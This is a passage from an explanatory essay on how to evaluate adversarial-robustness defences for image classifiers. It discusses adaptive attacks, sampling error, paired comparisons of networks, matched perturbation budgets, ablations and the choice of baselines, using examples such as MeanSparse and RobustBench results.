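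That adaptive test comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020), which re-examined a series of published defences. Many of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but the defences still failed against better ones. Amini and colleagues had a similar experience with MeanSparse.

Some additions to adversarially trained networks hold up because they are meant to improve something other than robustness. MixedNUTS combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary, more accurate one. Its developers ran their own adaptive version of AutoAttack and reported the lower result, 41.80% instead of 41.91% on CIFAR-100. Its robust half appears to be the WideResNet-70-16 that leads the CIFAR-100 track with 42.66%. If so, the combination loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy and gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy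 (83.08% against 75.22%). This result is believable, and for many users it is more useful than another point of robustness.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack leaves some uncertainty, because the test images are only a sample. If a network has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the margins are:

| Test images | Margin |
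|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many images. This takes a lot of compute when AutoAttack has to run on every image.

A software demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows how misleading a tiny sample can be. It takes a CIFAR-10 network with 59.53% accuracy under the full AutoAttack and runs only two of the four attacks, on 50 images. The network classifies 46 of them correctly without an attack. APGD-CE breaks 19, and the second attack breaks one more, which leaves 26 of 50, or 52%. The weaker test gives the lower figure because these 50 images happen to be harder than average. The 52% only illustrates how to use the software, but published tests on a few hundred images have the same problem to a lesser degree.

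A lead of 0.08 points on 5,000 images, as in the first MeanSparse claim, is four images. The margin of error for each of the two networks is about 70 images either way.

Amini and colleagues give little attention to how much their results depend on the choice of test images. They argue that significance tests are unnecessary because their method involves no training and repeated runs of the attacks give nearly the same result. Both points are right, but they concern variation from training and from the attacks. Rerunning an attack on the same images doesn't show how the network would do on different ones.

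### Comparing two networks on the same images

The margins of error in the table are too wide for comparing two networks tested on the same photographs. Some photographs are difficult for every network, so a sample with many of them lowers both scores but changes the difference between them much less. Treating the two results as if they came from separate samples ignores this correlation.

A paired comparison looks only at the images on which the networks differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the new defence gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. Then

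$$\text{gain}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{margin}\approx\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Images that both networks classify correctly, or that both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy between them. A gain of 1.16 points on 5,000 images, for example, is a net gain of 58 images. The split in the last two rows is invented, since the leaderboard publishes only totals.

| Method | Only new defence right | Only baseline right | Gain and margin |
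|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as separate samples | | | 1.16 ± 1.9 points |
| Paired, 1,000 disagreements | 529 | 471 | 1.16 ± 1.2 points |
| Paired, 100 disagreements | 79 | 21 | 1.16 ± 0.4 points |

Whether a gain is convincing depends on how often the two networks disagree. A small addition to a frozen network probably changes few answers, so even a modest gain may be convincing. Two networks with different architectures disagree far more often, so the same gain is weaker evidence.

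The four-image lead is not statistically significant even in the best case, where the networks differed on exactly four images and the new one won all four. A result that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land on the same side. The new network would have to win six out of six to bring that below one in twenty. If the two networks were Swin-L and a modified ConvNeXt-L, they must have disagreed on many more than four images. With 400 disagreements, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points, ten times the claimed gain.

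This test still compares only two particular sets of weights, and a claim that a training method is better also has to allow for random variation between training runs. Few groups can afford to train every ImageNet network several times, which is a good reason to distrust small gains from new training methods more than small gains from additions to a fixed network.

None of these margins accounts for the possibility that the attack was too weak. MeanSparse's 2.56-point gain on Swin-L amounts to 128 images, which is well beyond sampling error by any method, but it disappeared when the stronger attack lowered the modified network's accuracy by 3.2 points.

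### Making the baseline match

A new defence and its baseline should be tested with exactly the same perturbation budget. Several CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard use a budget of 0.031, which is about 7.9/255, while the others use 8/255. Amini and colleagues measured their unmodified ResNet-18 at many budgets, and its accuracy fell from 54.11% at 7/255 to 49.12% at 8/255. At that rate, a difference of 0.1/255 changes accuracy by about half a percentage point, which is more than the improvement some papers claim.

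The ranking can also change with the budget for the same network with and without an addition. At 1/255, MeanSparse with $\alpha=0.35$ lowered this ResNet-18's accuracy from 81.10% to 79.60%. At 16/255, it raised accuracy from 11.97% to 15.44%. (These are APGD results, without BPDA.)

Training data can affect robust accuracy more than the defence does. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra data has 65.87%. A later network with the same architecture and 50 million synthetic images reaches 70.69%. A defence built on the later network could appear 13 points better than the first network even if the defence itself added no robustness.

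Additional training data is a serious problem outside the ImageNet leaderboard, but less so on it, since 29 of its 30 models use none, according to *VanillaBench*. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. Most of the training took place in a lightweight first stage, with the intensive adversarial training saved for the end, which kept the computation manageable. This result is 11 points above the best entry on the leaderboard, so a defence built on the same model and data has to be compared with it.

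When a defence combines adversarial training with something else, the comparison needs three networks: one with only adversarial training, one with only the addition, and one with both. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the parts of a defence one at a time for this reason. The re-tests in this section each cover part of this comparison. Athalye and colleagues tested the image transformations without adversarial training and showed that the transformations did nothing by themselves. The MeanSparse re-tests covered the combination and showed that the layer didn't help a network that was already robust.

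Amini and colleagues also tested the layer alone, on an ordinary ResNet-18. With $\alpha=0.35$, it raised accuracy from 4.86% to 14.52% at 2/255, but only from 0.00% to 0.03% at 4/255. They conclude that the layer is useful only on top of adversarial training. Without these results, a reader might have credited the layer with some of the 62.12%.

### Attacking both networks equally hard

The new defence and the baseline should face the same attacks, but using the same software and settings isn't enough, because an attack that suits the baseline may fail against an added component for reasons unrelated to robustness. The tester has to work out how each part of the defence could block an attack, then build an attack that gets past it. For an adversarially trained network without additions, this usually means a strong PGD attack with enough steps and restarts. MeanSparse needed BPDA, and random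 resizing needed averaged gradients.

When a network is tested with several attacks, an image has to count as correctly classified only if it survives all of them, as in AutoAttack. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 60, so the network has 60% accuracy under the first and 70% under the second. Its accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 40%, since only images 61 to 100 survive. Averaging the two accuracies would give 65%, and adding weaker attacks would raise the average without making the network more robust.

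Pooling also makes the test fairer in the other direction. The pools for the new defence and the baseline should each include adversarial examples computed on the other network. Each network is then tested on every example anyone tried, which removes most of the objection that one of them was attacked more often.

Developers could reasonably object that this is a lot to ask, because a good adaptive attack can take longer to design than the defence. They are also best placed to design the attack but have the least to gain from its success. They can make testing easier for others by releasing weights and code. The leaderboard could correct the MeanSparse results because the modified networks were public, unlike the logit-paired networks behind the 27.9% reported by Kannan and colleagues.

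### Ensemble adversarial training as a baseline today

The ensemble-trained networks are still a useful baseline for defences claimed to protect against transfer attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They are free to download, and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 loses only about half a percentage point of clean accuracy, which few robust networks come close to matching. A defence of this kind that can't beat them under modern transfer attacks isn't worth pursuing.

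Adversarially trained networks are also the right control for the older defences that used them as a backbone. Measuring what random resizing adds to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 requires testing that network with and without the resizing. Swin-L would be a much stronger baseline, but comparing against it would not isolate the effect of the resizing.

Ensemble adversarially trained networks are too weak to be the main baseline for a new claim. Their white-box accuracy is close to zero at 16/255, so nearly any PGD-trained network beats them there. Tramèr and colleagues designed them to resist transfer attacks, but by 2019 even those attacks fooled them on about four images in five. A new defence against transfer attacks should therefore be compared with both PubDef and a PGD-trained network that has the same backbone.

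Guo and colleagues had a better excuse for comparing against ensemble adversarial training than a developer would have now. When they chose it, it was the strongest published defence of its kind on ImageNet, and there was no convincing PGD-trained ImageNet network, whereas a developer today can download several.
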